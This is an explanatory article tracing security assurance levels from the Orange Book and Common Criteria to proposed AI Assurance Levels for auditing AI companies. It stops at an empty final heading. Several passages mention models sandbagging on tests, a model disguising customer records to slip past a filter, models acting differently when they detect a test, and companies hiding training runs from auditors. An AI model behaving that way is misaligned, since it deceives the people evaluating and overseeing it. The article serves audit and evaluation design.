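# Graded assurance levels: what the Orange Book and the Common Criteria can teach about certifying AI systems

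## What were the Orange Book and the Common Criteria?

The Orange Book and the Common Criteria are two schemes governments have used to judge how far buyers can trust a computer product's security. The US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, formally the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, in August 1983. Government evaluators used it to sort products into seven classes, from D, the lowest, to A1, the highest. The Common Criteria replaced it in the late 1990s as an international standard and are still in force. The newest edition of their first part, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), came out in May 2026 and mostly revised terminology and corrected mistakes.

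Both schemes deal with *assurance*, meaning justified confidence that a system does what its maker claims. A password check is a feature, while assurance comes from evidence that nobody can get around it, gathered by reading the design, testing the product and trying to break in. An *assurance level* grades how much of that evidence someone examined, and how rigorously, before accepting the claim. A January 2026 proposal would revive the idea for AI by grading audits of AI companies on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

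### One computer, many clearances

Before the late 1960s, the military could protect a computer by locking it in a vault and running jobs in batches. Time-sharing made this inadequate because it let many people with different clearances use one machine at once from separate terminals. Steven Lipner, who worked on the Air Force's version of this problem at the time, gives an example in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). The Military Airlift Command ran a cargo and passenger service that was almost entirely unclassified, but its occasional secret missions used the same aircraft and crews. The command therefore wanted to process classified missions on a mainframe that people without any clearance also used.

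A task force of experts reported in 1970 that the technology of the day could not do this safely. The Air Force still needed it, and in 1972 it convened a panel that put the cost of going without such machines at $100 million a year. The panel proposed a design called the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that stands between programs and data and checks each request against the security rules. It has to mediate every access, protect itself from tampering, and be small and simple enough for people to analyse and test completely. The assurance comes from the last condition, because an evaluator can only find out whether the first two hold if the mechanism is small enough to study.

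At first the government meant to pay for such systems itself. Its most ambitious project, a rebuild of the Multics operating system around a reference monitor, ended in 1976 when the funding collapsed. In the late 1970s, Steve Walker of the Office of the Secretary of Defense changed the strategy so that the Defense Department would publish criteria, commercial vendors would build products to meet them, and government staff would rate the results. Lipner could not establish what prompted the change, though he notes that vendors disliked it less than building to government specifications. The department opened a Computer Security Center inside the National Security Agency in 1981, and the Orange Book followed two years later.

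The criteria had to rate the commercial products vendors already had, and few of these contained anything as compact as a reference monitor. They therefore use a looser term, the *trusted computing base*, which means all the hardware, firmware and software on which the system's security depends. Anything outside the base can be faulty, or even hostile, without breaking the security rules. The base can range from a small kernel in a carefully designed system to nearly all of an ordinary operating system with security added later. The Department of Defense (1985), in the edition that made the criteria a department-wide standard, put systems with such large, complex bases in the lower classes because they can't be tested exhaustively and a later break-in always remains possible.

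### The Orange Book classes

The classes include requirements for two kinds of access control. Under *discretionary* access control, users decide who else may open their files. Under *mandatory* access control, the system decides by comparing the file's label with the user's clearance, and the user cannot override the decision.

The mandatory rule has an exact form. Every label combines a rank, such as Secret, with a set of categories, such as particular projects. Write *r* for the rank and *K* for the set of categories. A program acting for a user may read a file only if

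*r*(program) ≥ *r*(file) and *K*(program) ⊇ *K*(file),

and it may write to a file only if

*r*(program) ≤ *r*(file) and *K*(program) ⊆ *K*(file).

The second condition stops a program running at Secret from writing to an unclassified file. This is meant to defeat Trojan horses. Without it, a cleared user could run a doctored program in good faith, and the program could copy secrets into a file that anyone can read.

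Even then, one program can signal to another through a *covert channel*, for instance by varying its load on the machine while the other times the delays. The Department of Defense considered 100 bits per second a high rate for such a channel and accepted channels slower than one bit per second in most settings.

The table condenses the criteria. Each class keeps the requirements of the classes below it, sometimes in a stricter form.

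| Class | Features it adds | Assurance it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D, Minimal protection | None; for products that failed to reach a higher class | None |
| C1, Discretionary security protection | Login with passwords or similar; users control the sharing of files | Tests that the mechanisms work as documented and have no obvious bypass |
| C2, Controlled access protection | Sharing rules down to the single user; an audit log that ties actions to individuals; no leftover data in reused storage | A search for obvious flaws in the isolation of data and the protection of the log |
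| B1, Labeled security protection | Labels and mandatory access control | A model of the security policy, which may be informal; expert analysis of design documents, source code and object code; removal or neutralising of every flaw found |
| B2, Structured protection | Mandatory control over all resources, including devices; a trusted path for login; separate operator and administrator roles | A formal policy model with proof of its consistency; a modular trusted computing base; a search for covert storage channels; strict control of changes |
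| B3, Security domains | Lists that can exclude named people; automatic alerts to a security administrator; safe recovery after a crash | A trusted computing base that meets the reference monitor conditions, with non-essential code removed; no design flaws found in testing |
| A1, Verified design | None | A formal specification of the design, checked against the policy model by formal methods where tools exist; formal analysis of covert channels; secure distribution to customers |

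A1 has the same security features as B3 and differs only in requiring more evidence that they work. At the other steps up from C1, features and scrutiny rose together, so a vendor who wanted more scrutiny also had to add features. The testing guidelines became stricter too, requiring evaluators to devise at least five attacks on a product in division C, fifteen in division B and twenty-five in division A.

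A vendor applied to the Center, whose staff carried out the evaluation with full design documents and source code in hand. They then published a report and entered the product, with its class, on an Evaluated Products List. A place on the list did not authorise anyone to use the product for classified work. Other officials had to approve each installation, looking at its own users, data, buildings and procedures, a step called *accreditation*. (In the vocabulary of 1985, "certification" meant the technical assessment of an installation that fed into this approval. The Common Criteria attach the word to the product, which is the sense it has here.)

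### How features and assurance came apart

Bundling functionality with assurance suited the Pentagon but few others. A company that wanted B2-level scrutiny for a hospital records system, for example, had to build in sensitivity labels and clearances even if hospitals had no use for them. By the end of the 1980s, specialists could see that functionality and assurance could be separated, and the National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991) treated them as potentially independent aspects of security.

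European governments acted on the distinction. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom merged their national schemes into SOG-IS's *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria*, or ITSEC, whose version 1.2 dates from June 1991. (SOG-IS was an informal group of senior officials advising the European Community.) Under ITSEC, the vendor stated the product's security features, and evaluators graded the assurance separately, from E0 (a failure) to E6. A product could therefore carry a double rating, such as FC2-E3, the example in UC Davis' *Evaluating Systems*, a set of lecture slides from 2025. FC2 names a set of features, and E3 is the level of assurance.

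This opened evaluation to any kind of product, since the criteria no longer assumed an operating system that handles secrets. It also created a new weakness, because one or two people at the vendor often wrote the statement of features and no official review assessed its quality. According to UC Davis, critics worried that evaluators checked whether a product matched its claims but not whether the claims made sense. The Federal Criteria, an American draft of 1992, introduced a partial remedy called the protection profile, which let someone other than the vendor write the requirements for a whole category of products.

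The Common Criteria joined these strands. They also addressed a complaint from vendors who sold on both sides of the Atlantic and had been going through evaluation twice. Version 2.0 appeared in May 1998. An arrangement for mutual recognition of results followed, and the international standards bodies adopted the text in June 1999, according to the notice in version 2.1. By 2015, by Lipner's count, 17 countries were conducting evaluations and nine more accepted the results.

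### The documents and the seven levels

Three terms from Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022) are enough to read a certificate. The *target of evaluation* is everything inside the boundary of the evaluation. It may be a complete product or only part of one, such as the cryptographic co-processor on a chip, or a database without the client software people use to reach it.

The *security target* is the vendor's document about that particular target of evaluation. It lists the threats the product should counter, the assumptions about its surroundings, the features that counter the threats and the assurance requirements the evaluators will apply. Vendors choose the features and the assurance requirements from two separate catalogues, whose standardised wording lets readers compare products.

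A *protection profile* has much the same contents as a security target but names no product. It states what a whole category of products, such as firewalls or mobile devices, should provide. Customers or technical groups can write one, and a vendor can then claim that its security target conforms to it. Some profiles require *exact conformance*, which means the vendor may not add requirements of its own.

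A vendor can choose assurance requirements from the catalogue one by one or take a ready-made package. Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) defines seven such packages, the Evaluation Assurance Levels. The last column below refers to *attack potential*, a measure of the effort an attack takes in expertise, resources, motivation and time.

| Level | Official name | What evaluators examine | Attack potential to withstand |
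| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | The product, its manuals and a basic specification; the developer need not help | A survey of publicly known weaknesses |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Also a basic design description and the developer's own test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Also fuller test coverage and the security of the development site | Basic |
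| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Also the modular design and part of the source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Also a semi-formal design description and a well-structured implementation | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | Also a formal model of the security policy | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Also a formal description of the design; evaluators rerun all the developer's tests instead of a sample | High |

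EAL4 is probably the highest level that a vendor can afford to reach with an existing product line. To reach a higher level, the developer has to plan for the evaluation from the start. A vendor may add individual requirements to a level (called augmentation) but may not remove any.

Unlike an Orange Book class, an EAL contains no features at all. B2 told a buyer that a product had mandatory access control and a trusted login path. EAL4 tells the buyer how hard the evaluators looked, and only the security target tells what they were looking at. A product with a single trivial security function could in principle earn a high EAL for it. (The United States has since moved away from EALs towards narrowly specified features and tests.)

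### One evaluation from claim to certificate

An imaginary vendor wants an EAL4 certificate for a database. Its staff begin by writing the security target. They include the database server in the evaluation and leave out the client software. The threats they list include a user who reads records without permission. Their assumptions include a locked server room and competent, honest administrators. They select login, access control and logging requirements from the catalogue of features.

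A laboratory working under a national scheme then evaluates the security target before evaluating the product. It checks whether the threats would be countered if the features work and the assumptions hold. A flawed security target stops the process, because a product cannot pass if its security target has failed.

The evaluators next check correctness. The vendor gives them interface specifications, design documents, source code for the security functions, the results of its own tests and records of how it controls changes and delivery. The evaluators study the design and a sample of the code. They repeat some of the vendor's tests, add their own, look for vulnerabilities and try to exploit what they find. Much of this work depends on expert judgement, which Part 1 of the Common Criteria acknowledges is hard to keep consistent between evaluators.

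Because of that difficulty, the laboratory's work gets a further check. The laboratory writes an evaluation technical report with an overall verdict of pass or fail and sends it to the evaluation authority, which runs the national scheme, sets the standards for evaluations and monitors their quality. If the authority is satisfied after inspecting the results, the scheme issues the certificate and can list the product in a public catalogue. The criteria cover only the evaluation up to the verdict, and each scheme sets its own rules for certification.

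### What a certificate means

Our vendor's certificate means that evaluators examined the evidence EAL4 calls for and concluded that the target of evaluation meets the functional requirements in its security target. The certificate applies to the *evaluated configuration*, the exact version and settings they examined. A large product can run in many configurations, but the manual for the certified one may allow only one or a few of them. A customer who turns on an option outside that manual is running a configuration that nobody evaluated.

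The certificate does not cover the rest of the product. This is easy to miss because public catalogues tend to list the commercial product by name, and Part 1 of the Common Criteria warns readers not to treat such an entry as an evaluation of the whole. The certificate also does not cover the conditions in which the product is used. Our evaluators assumed the locked room and the honest administrators, and did not visit any customer to check. The criteria also exclude the mathematical strength of encryption algorithms, so a scheme that needs it assessed must arrange that separately.

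An EAL4 rating also does not mean that the product is free of vulnerabilities. At EAL4, evaluators judge whether an attacker with enhanced-basic potential could break in. A weakness that only a stronger attacker could exploit counts as "residual", and a product that has one can still pass.

Before relying on the result, buyers therefore have to check that the threats in the security target match the threats they face and that their premises satisfy its assumptions. Their staff also have to install and run the product as the evaluated manual directs. If any of these conditions fails, the assurance does not apply to their installation. Even if all of them hold, whoever is responsible for the risk still has to decide whether the product suits the job, as accrediting officials did under the Orange Book.

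An evaluation result can also become outdated. Once a product is in use, people will probably find errors that the evaluators missed. The developer can then fix the product or rewrite the security target to exclude the newly found vulnerability. The standard permits both, but after either change the old result may not be valid without a re-evaluation.

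## What does a higher assurance level add, and what could add it for AI?

Each higher level on the old assurance scale added a new kind of evidence, which could expose mistakes that the evidence for lower levels would miss. For example, the Orange Book's mandatory access control forbids a program running at Secret from writing to an unclassified file. Suppose a vendor claims that its operating system enforces this rule, and evaluators set out to check.

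### Six kinds of evidence for one rule

The assurance levels begin with functional tests. For example, a tester logs in at Secret and tries to write to an unclassified file, and the system refuses. This shows that the mechanism exists and works in the cases tested. But an operating system accepts far more sequences of commands than anyone can try, and an attacker will look for the untried ones.

Design documents help the evaluators see where else to look. The evaluators might learn, for instance, that the backup utility bypasses the access check when it copies files, a possibility no tester had considered.

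The Orange Book also required structured design from level B2 upward. Evaluators learn little from reading the code if the trusted part is large and any line in it can change any data. Once the developers have split it into modules with narrow interfaces, evaluators can study each module by itself. They can also start to argue that no program outside the trusted computing base, including those nobody tested, can break the rule.

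A program can leak secrets without making any forbidden read or write. For example, a Secret program can repeatedly fill the disk and empty it while an unclassified program keeps trying to create a small file. The unclassified program treats each failure as a one and each success as a zero. To find such covert channels, evaluators list the resources that programs at different levels share, work out which of these one program can alter and another can observe, and estimate how fast each channel could leak information. At ten bits a second, a page of 3,000 characters (24,000 bits) would take 40 minutes to leak.

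A formal model restates the policy as mathematics. Let *s* be a state of the system, meaning a record of which programs have which files open for reading or writing, and call *s* secure if every access in it satisfies the label conditions. The modellers then prove that

the starting state *s*₀ is secure, and

if *s* is secure and the model allows operation *o*, then *o*(*s*) is secure.

By induction, every state the system can reach is secure, no matter how long it runs or in what order the operations occur. No amount of testing can prove this. But the theorem is about the model, which the product may not follow.

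At A1, developers narrowed this gap by checking a formal specification of the design against the model. A gap remained between the specification and the running code. The Orange Book required only an informal argument that the two matched, because proofs about source code were beyond the technology of the time.

The higher assurance levels work only if someone can write down exactly what the system must never do, and if the mechanism that prevents it is small enough for people to analyse in full. Tests are easy to apply to AI because they need neither condition, but the higher levels mostly don't carry over.

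### What a trained neural network lacks

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps that depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers choose the arrangement of the steps and the training data. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights until the outputs score well. Nobody writes the rule that determines which requests the finished model answers or refuses.

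The rule about Secret files compares two labels, which a computer can do exactly. Nobody has a formula for checking that a model doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, because whether a text helps depends on what the reader already knows and intends. The same paragraph about growing bacteria may be useful to a brewer, a student and a poisoner. A developer can train a second network to judge the model's answers, but then that network is the specification, and nobody can state the rule it follows.

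Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, finds a similar difficulty in ordinary software. A database is like a car's engine, in that it is fairly clear what counts as correct. A user interface is more like the seat, for which there are guidelines and preferences but no formula. Most of what people want from a language model is closer to the user interface than to the database.

An AI model fails the condition about size even though its mechanism is completely open to inspection. A developer can give evaluators every weight, much as vendors once handed over source code. But weights are only the outcome of training, without the programmers' decisions that source code records, usually with names and comments. Any weight may contribute to any answer, so evaluators cannot pick out a small part that enforces the refusals and declare the rest harmless, as they could with a well-designed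 trusted computing base.

Formal methods do yield theorems about networks when the question is narrow enough. The usual example concerns an image classifier *f* and one image *x*. The theorem states that

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*,

or in words, that no alteration of size *ε* or less changes the label. A common type of unit passes its input on if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. A proof may therefore have to consider two cases per unit, and as many as 2ⁿ for *n* units. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford managed this kind of proof for aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 units each, by avoiding most of the case splits. Later tools handle much larger networks. The theorem still covers only the surroundings of one image, though, and it would hold just as well if the label were wrong. Language has no good counterpart to *ε*,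 since one changed word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one.

AI systems now write proofs longer than any human team would attempt, so the size of a network may turn out to be less of an obstacle than stating the theorem to be proved.

### Proving the software around the model

Proofs about the software around the neural network are still possible. The Orange Book's trusted computing base confined users' programs without requiring them to be correct. A certifier could treat an AI model the same way and ask for proofs about the sandbox it runs in, the code that checks its requests for access and the store that holds its weights.

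Until recently, proving that code meets its specification took too much work to be practical. The operating system kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers proved that the code does exactly what its specification says for every input (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026). The work took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

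EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a much faster project, in which Anthropic and a verification startup, Theorem, had the language model Claude write the proofs. They started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds open-source libraries huge numbers of generated inputs to make them crash. They turned existing tests into mathematical statements about compiled programs, and in a few weeks Claude proved these for 239 test entry points in 123 libraries. The proofs guarantee that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The original tests only sampled those inputs.

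OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total, including some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

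The comparison with seL4 makes the new work look somewhat stronger than it is. The seL4 proof covers everything in the kernel's specification, whereas a program that meets the new work's guarantee, "does not crash", can still give the wrong answer every time. The guarantee also assumes a single-threaded program running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor, with a fixed memory budget.

Other teams have worked on stronger properties and more common hardware. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's agents to prove security properties of the library behind Signal, the encrypted messenger. One of these properties, forward secrecy, means that an attacker who steals the current keys still cannot read earlier messages. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reported an end-to-end proof for a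 program running under Linux on x86, a processor design that is more widely used but harder to model. All three projects worked on compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* why it need not matter that a language model wrote a proof. A small checking program, itself verified, rejects any invalid proof, so a model that hallucinates has to try again. Evaluators therefore don't need to read the 6.5 million lines of proof that DeepMind's agents wrote for Signal, but they do need to read the 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description on which the proof rests, which are three times as long as seL4's code. If those lines are wrong, the checker will accept a proof of the wrong thing.

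Specifications are also where errors now turn up. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark for AI systems that write code with proofs, and found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. The benchmark's makers had accepted all of them. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, collect similar cases. In one study they cite, an agent got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile, but only 60.5% of its statements were faithful to the original.

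In another of their cases, researchers gave a translation tool the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The tool declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false step became provable.

For an AI certificate, proofs about the software around the model can cover any limit that can be written as a permission. Suppose a company's AI agent answers customers' email. Engineers could in principle prove that the agent can write only to addresses on an approved list, whatever the model outputs, and the proof would still hold if the model were replaced. They could not prove that its emails are honest, or that it won't talk a customer into something harmful, because the agent would do that harm in emails it is allowed to send. A chatbot likewise does most of its good and harm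 through messages it is permitted to send. Engineering work also remains, because the three projects dealt with single programs on ordinary processors, while the largest models run on many graphics chips at once.

### Earlier certificates for machine learning

Designers of machine learning certificates had to find other things to grade. In 2021 the inspection company TÜV Austria and the Johannes Kepler University Linz published an audit catalogue covering software development, functional requirements, data quality, data protection and ethics. Its four criticality levels grade how badly an application's decisions could affect people, the environment or organisations, whereas an EAL grades the evidence for a product's security. The catalogue covered only low-risk applications of supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples.

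In 2023, Anisetti and colleagues proposed collecting evidence of properties such as fairness, robustness and privacy from the training data, the training process and the finished model. This is closer to the older criteria's practice of examining how a system was designed and built as well as testing it. The approach suits a model with one job better than a general-purpose model, which has no fixed list of tasks to check.

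### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outsiders to verify what leading AI companies claim about safety and security, using information the companies do not publish, and to examine each company as a whole instead of a single model. Its AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. A high grade does not mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

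The levels use several technical terms. With *black-box* access, auditors send inputs to a model and see its outputs. *White-box* access includes the weights and all the model's other internals, and *gray-box* access lies in between. *Red-teaming* means attacking a system to provoke failures. *Sandbagging* means that a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test. *Hardware attestation* is a cryptographic report from a chip on what it is running. Brundage and colleagues give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

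| Level | Duration | Access (each level adds to the one before) | Methods | Estimated cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box use of several model versions, with the model's written reasoning and output scores; the option to switch safety filters off; written statements from the company; organisation chart | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming; review of documents; interviews with key staff about governance | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots done |
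| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Gray-box use of key systems with all safeguards removable; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; safety cases; part of the training data; staff in several departments | Repeating a sample of the company's own tests; extensive red-teaming; a search for sandbagging; statistical signatures that show whether the audited model is the deployed one; comparison of practice with policy | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
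| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; a fully detailed safety case; computing logs with cryptographic proof of origin; internal messages about safety; authority to examine any system or decision | Automated monitoring of models, deployments and computing use; interpretability research; detection of undisclosed training; review of major decisions as they happen | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 if large investments begin soon |
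| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; inspection of weights and deployment settings; short-notice visits to sites; full access for several independently chosen teams | Hardware attestation; destructive tests of sample chips; formally verified logging tools; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the verification methods themselves | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 if large investments begin soon |

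An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, such as writing working exploit code, along with basic failures of safeguards and glaring gaps between policies and documentation. It will miss abilities that only skilled prompting brings out, undisclosed systems and training runs, differences between the documents and what staff do, and deliberate concealment. Auditors take the company's word for most things. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call this an audit.

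At AAL-2 the auditors rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. They can catch sloppiness, basic failures of security controls, cherry-picked results and policies that staff ignore, at least in the areas they examine. They could report, for example, that they reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. They still assume that their samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them, so they can miss sophisticated fraud, long-running concealment and "shadow" systems outside the sample.

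Most concealment should fail at AAL-3. If the auditors can account for the company's computing power, they can detect a large undisclosed training run. They should also notice significant safety gaps, material misstatements and changes that invalidate earlier findings. A certificate at this level degrades automatically after a material change. The auditors could still miss tampering with the monitoring system, collusion between several parties and compromised chips from a supplier, among other things. This level of assurance depends on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party would still not rely on it when the stakes are very high.

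They borrow AAL-4 from arms control treaty verification and suggest that it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China. Auditors at this level should detect even fairly small hidden training runs, systems with their safeguards removed, and selective disclosure. The remaining risks are evasion by methods the verification's designers never imagined and unknown weaknesses in well-studied cryptographic algorithms.

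The type of auditor also changes with the level. One small team with ordinary conflict-of-interest disclosures can carry out an AAL-1 audit. AAL-2 calls for an accredited organisation, and AAL-3 for several, funded from outside the company. AAL-4 would probably need government involvement. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

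Nobody appears to have published an audit that claims an AAL, although the date the paper gave for AAL-2 has passed. The paper does place some recent assessments at AAL-1, but this is its own interpretation of other people's work. Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit, and announced its plans for pilot audits in *The Launch of AVERI*. In the same post, Brundage acknowledges that the paper offers only a vision and that auditing standards need far more detail. AAL auditors do not yet have anything as definite as the published list of requirements that Orange Book evaluators had for each class in 1985.

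Safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). A White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls on developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, but the objection is fair, and a stated assurance level would let readers see how rigorous each assessment was.

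### Grading access instead of design

A vendor in the 1980s had to restructure its product to get from B1 to B2; being more open with the evaluators was not enough. An AI company could in principle get from AAL-1 to AAL-3 by opening its logs, records and meetings to auditors for several years, without changing how its models work.

The difference arises because the schemes guard against different adversaries. The Orange Book's main adversary was a hostile user or a Trojan horse, and vendors routinely opened their files to the evaluators. The higher AALs are designed to guard against a company that might lie. This is a sensible worry when the company holds so much of the evidence, and the old schemes offer little help with it.

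The top level of the new scale, AAL-4, supports a different sort of conclusion. In the example Brundage and colleagues give, hardware attestation and cryptographic logs confirm compliance with agreed restrictions on fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model. That is a finding about the company's conduct, and it would leave open how the model behaves in untested situations. Among the uncertainties that remain at AAL-3, they list unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques, the methods for making models behave as intended. Hardware attestation at AAL-4 can establish which model is running, but it cannot remove that uncertainty. Formal proof is part of AAL-4, as it was of A1, but the auditors want it to show that the logging software is correct.

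Access makes better evidence possible but doesn't guarantee it. Auditors need some access to a model's internals to check them for signs of sandbagging, and they need a company's records to repeat its tests. The methods in the table do become more demanding at each level. But auditors with every weight and every log may still have no method that answers the question. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. A buyer who saw only the AAL on a label would not know how well anyone understands the model.

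### What safety cases and interpretability can add

The closest thing in the AALs to the old design evidence is the *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers of safety-critical engineering systems already write them. The developer breaks a top claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and attaches evidence to each. At AAL-2 the auditors verify most or all aspects of the company's safety cases, and at AAL-3 they directly verify every material aspect.

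For the email agent, the top claim might be that it will not leak customer records to outsiders. The argument could rest on three smaller claims: the agent can write only to approved addresses, a filter catches any records in the agent's messages to those addresses, and the model does not disguise records to get past the filter. Engineers might support the first claim with a formal proof, the second with tests and the third with red-teaming.

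Suppose the auditors put their confidence in these at 99.9%, 95% and 80%. The top claim needs all three, so their confidence in it cannot exceed 80%. In the worst case the doubts add up, which gives

1 − (0.001 + 0.05 + 0.20) = 0.749,

or about 75%. A better proof about the addresses would hardly change the result, while better evidence about the model's behaviour could change it a good deal. A bare list of passed tests would not show this.

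Such numbers are rarely more than informed guesses, and a safety case creates no new evidence. The company writes the safety case, as it does the security target, and may leave out the threat that matters most. For example, none of the three claims above covers an employee who adds a journalist to the approved list. Auditors therefore have to look for missing claims as well as check the stated ones. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to develop safety cases for whole organisations, which would combine evidence about models, computing hardware and governance. They regard the AALs as an early step towards this.

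Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network as it produces an answer, might one day replace reading design documents. At AAL-2, auditors use a model's internals to look for sandbagging. AAL-3 calls for "comprehensive interpretability research" but doesn't specify what result would count as a pass.

Interpretability can currently help auditors more in discrediting a safety test result than in confirming one. If researchers found a pattern of internal activity that appeared whenever a model treated a prompt as a test, they could suppress the pattern and run the test again. If the model then did something dangerous that it had avoided before, the auditors would have good reason to distrust the earlier result. They would learn much less if nothing changed, because the model might represent the same thing in another way that the researchers had not found. Analysts of covert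 channels could at least start from a list of the resources that programs shared, but nobody has a comparable list for a large network.

For now, interpretability is a way to find faults, like testing and attempted break-ins. For it to support a claim that a fault is absent, researchers would have to explain enough of a model's workings to show that the rest cannot affect the behaviour in question. Evaluators could begin to make that kind of argument at B2 because the developers had built the system to allow it.

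## How was the required level matched to the risk?

The Orange Book defined seven classes but gave offices no rule for choosing one. A companion volume, the DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985), usually called the Yellow Book, supplied that rule. Officials compared the sensitivity of the most sensitive data on a system with the clearance of its least cleared user. The wider the gap, the higher the class they had to buy.

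### The risk index

An official rated the users and the data separately, each on a scale from 0 to 7.

| Rating | Least cleared user | Most sensitive data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No clearance | Unclassified |
| 1 | No clearance, but may see sensitive unclassified information | Sensitive but unclassified, such as financial or personal records |
| 2 | Confidential | Confidential, or sensitive unclassified with categories |
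| 3 | Secret | Secret, or Confidential with categories |
| 4 | Top Secret, ordinary background investigation | Secret with categories, at most one of them holding Secret data |
| 5 | Top Secret, special background investigation | Top Secret, or Secret with two or more categories holding Secret data |
| 6 | Also authorised for one category | Top Secret with categories, at most one of them holding Secret or Top Secret data |
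| 7 | Also authorised for several categories | Top Secret with two or more categories holding Secret or Top Secret data |

A category counts towards the data rating only if some users are not allowed to see it. Top Secret data scores two points more than Secret data because its loss would do "exceptionally grave" damage to national security, while the loss of Secret data would do "serious" damage.

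Write *u* for the users' rating and *d* for the data's. If *u* < *d*, then

risk index = *d* − *u*.

If *u* ≥ *d*, the index is 1 if the system holds a category that some users may not see, and 0 otherwise. The formula has one exception. A person with the ordinary Top Secret investigation scores 4 and Top Secret data without categories scores 5, but the index is 0 because that person is cleared to read the data.

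The index then gives a minimum class.

| Risk index | Open environment | Closed environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | C2 (C1 if no data is sensitive; no minimum if every user also needs to know everything on the system) | Same |
| 1 | B1 (B2 in some cases) | B1 (B2 in some cases) |
| 2 | B2 | B2 |
| 3 | B3 | B2 |
| 4 | A1 | B3 |
| 5 | None adequate | A1 |
| 6 or 7 | None adequate | None adequate |

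An environment is closed if the people who write and maintain the application programs have sufficient clearances (at least Secret for data at Secret or above) and if control over changes keeps malicious code out. If either condition fails, the environment is open, as most were. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985) explains that the columns differ because the main danger in a closed environment is an honest mistake in an application, and a B2 system confines such mistakes well enough to be adequate for a wider gap. The closed entry for index 5 comes from this document because a surviving copy of the Yellow Book has "none adequate" for closed environments too.

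If no class was adequate, the Center considered the job beyond the technology of the time. An office could still do it with guards, vetting and procedures, or by handling one level of data at a time and purging the machine between levels.

The classes were minimums, and the Center advised officials to consider a higher one if a system held a great deal of its most sensitive data or had many users with the lowest clearance. The Center knew that risk also depends on the severity of the threat and the importance of the mission, but it based the rule on the index alone because officials could apply the index uniformly.

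The Center also counted as a user anyone who receives output, or supplies input, that no responsible person reliably reviews, even if they never touch a terminal. For example, a system with Secret data and some users cleared only to Confidential has an index of 1 and needs B1. If it also produces unclassified reports for people without clearances, those readers count as users unless someone checks each report before it leaves. Counting them raises the index to 3, and B1 is no longer enough.

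A 1988 Department of Defense directive made the procedure binding. It kept only the classes for open environments, and any part of the department that wanted to use another method needed prior approval from an assistant secretary.

### The Pentagon's shared machine

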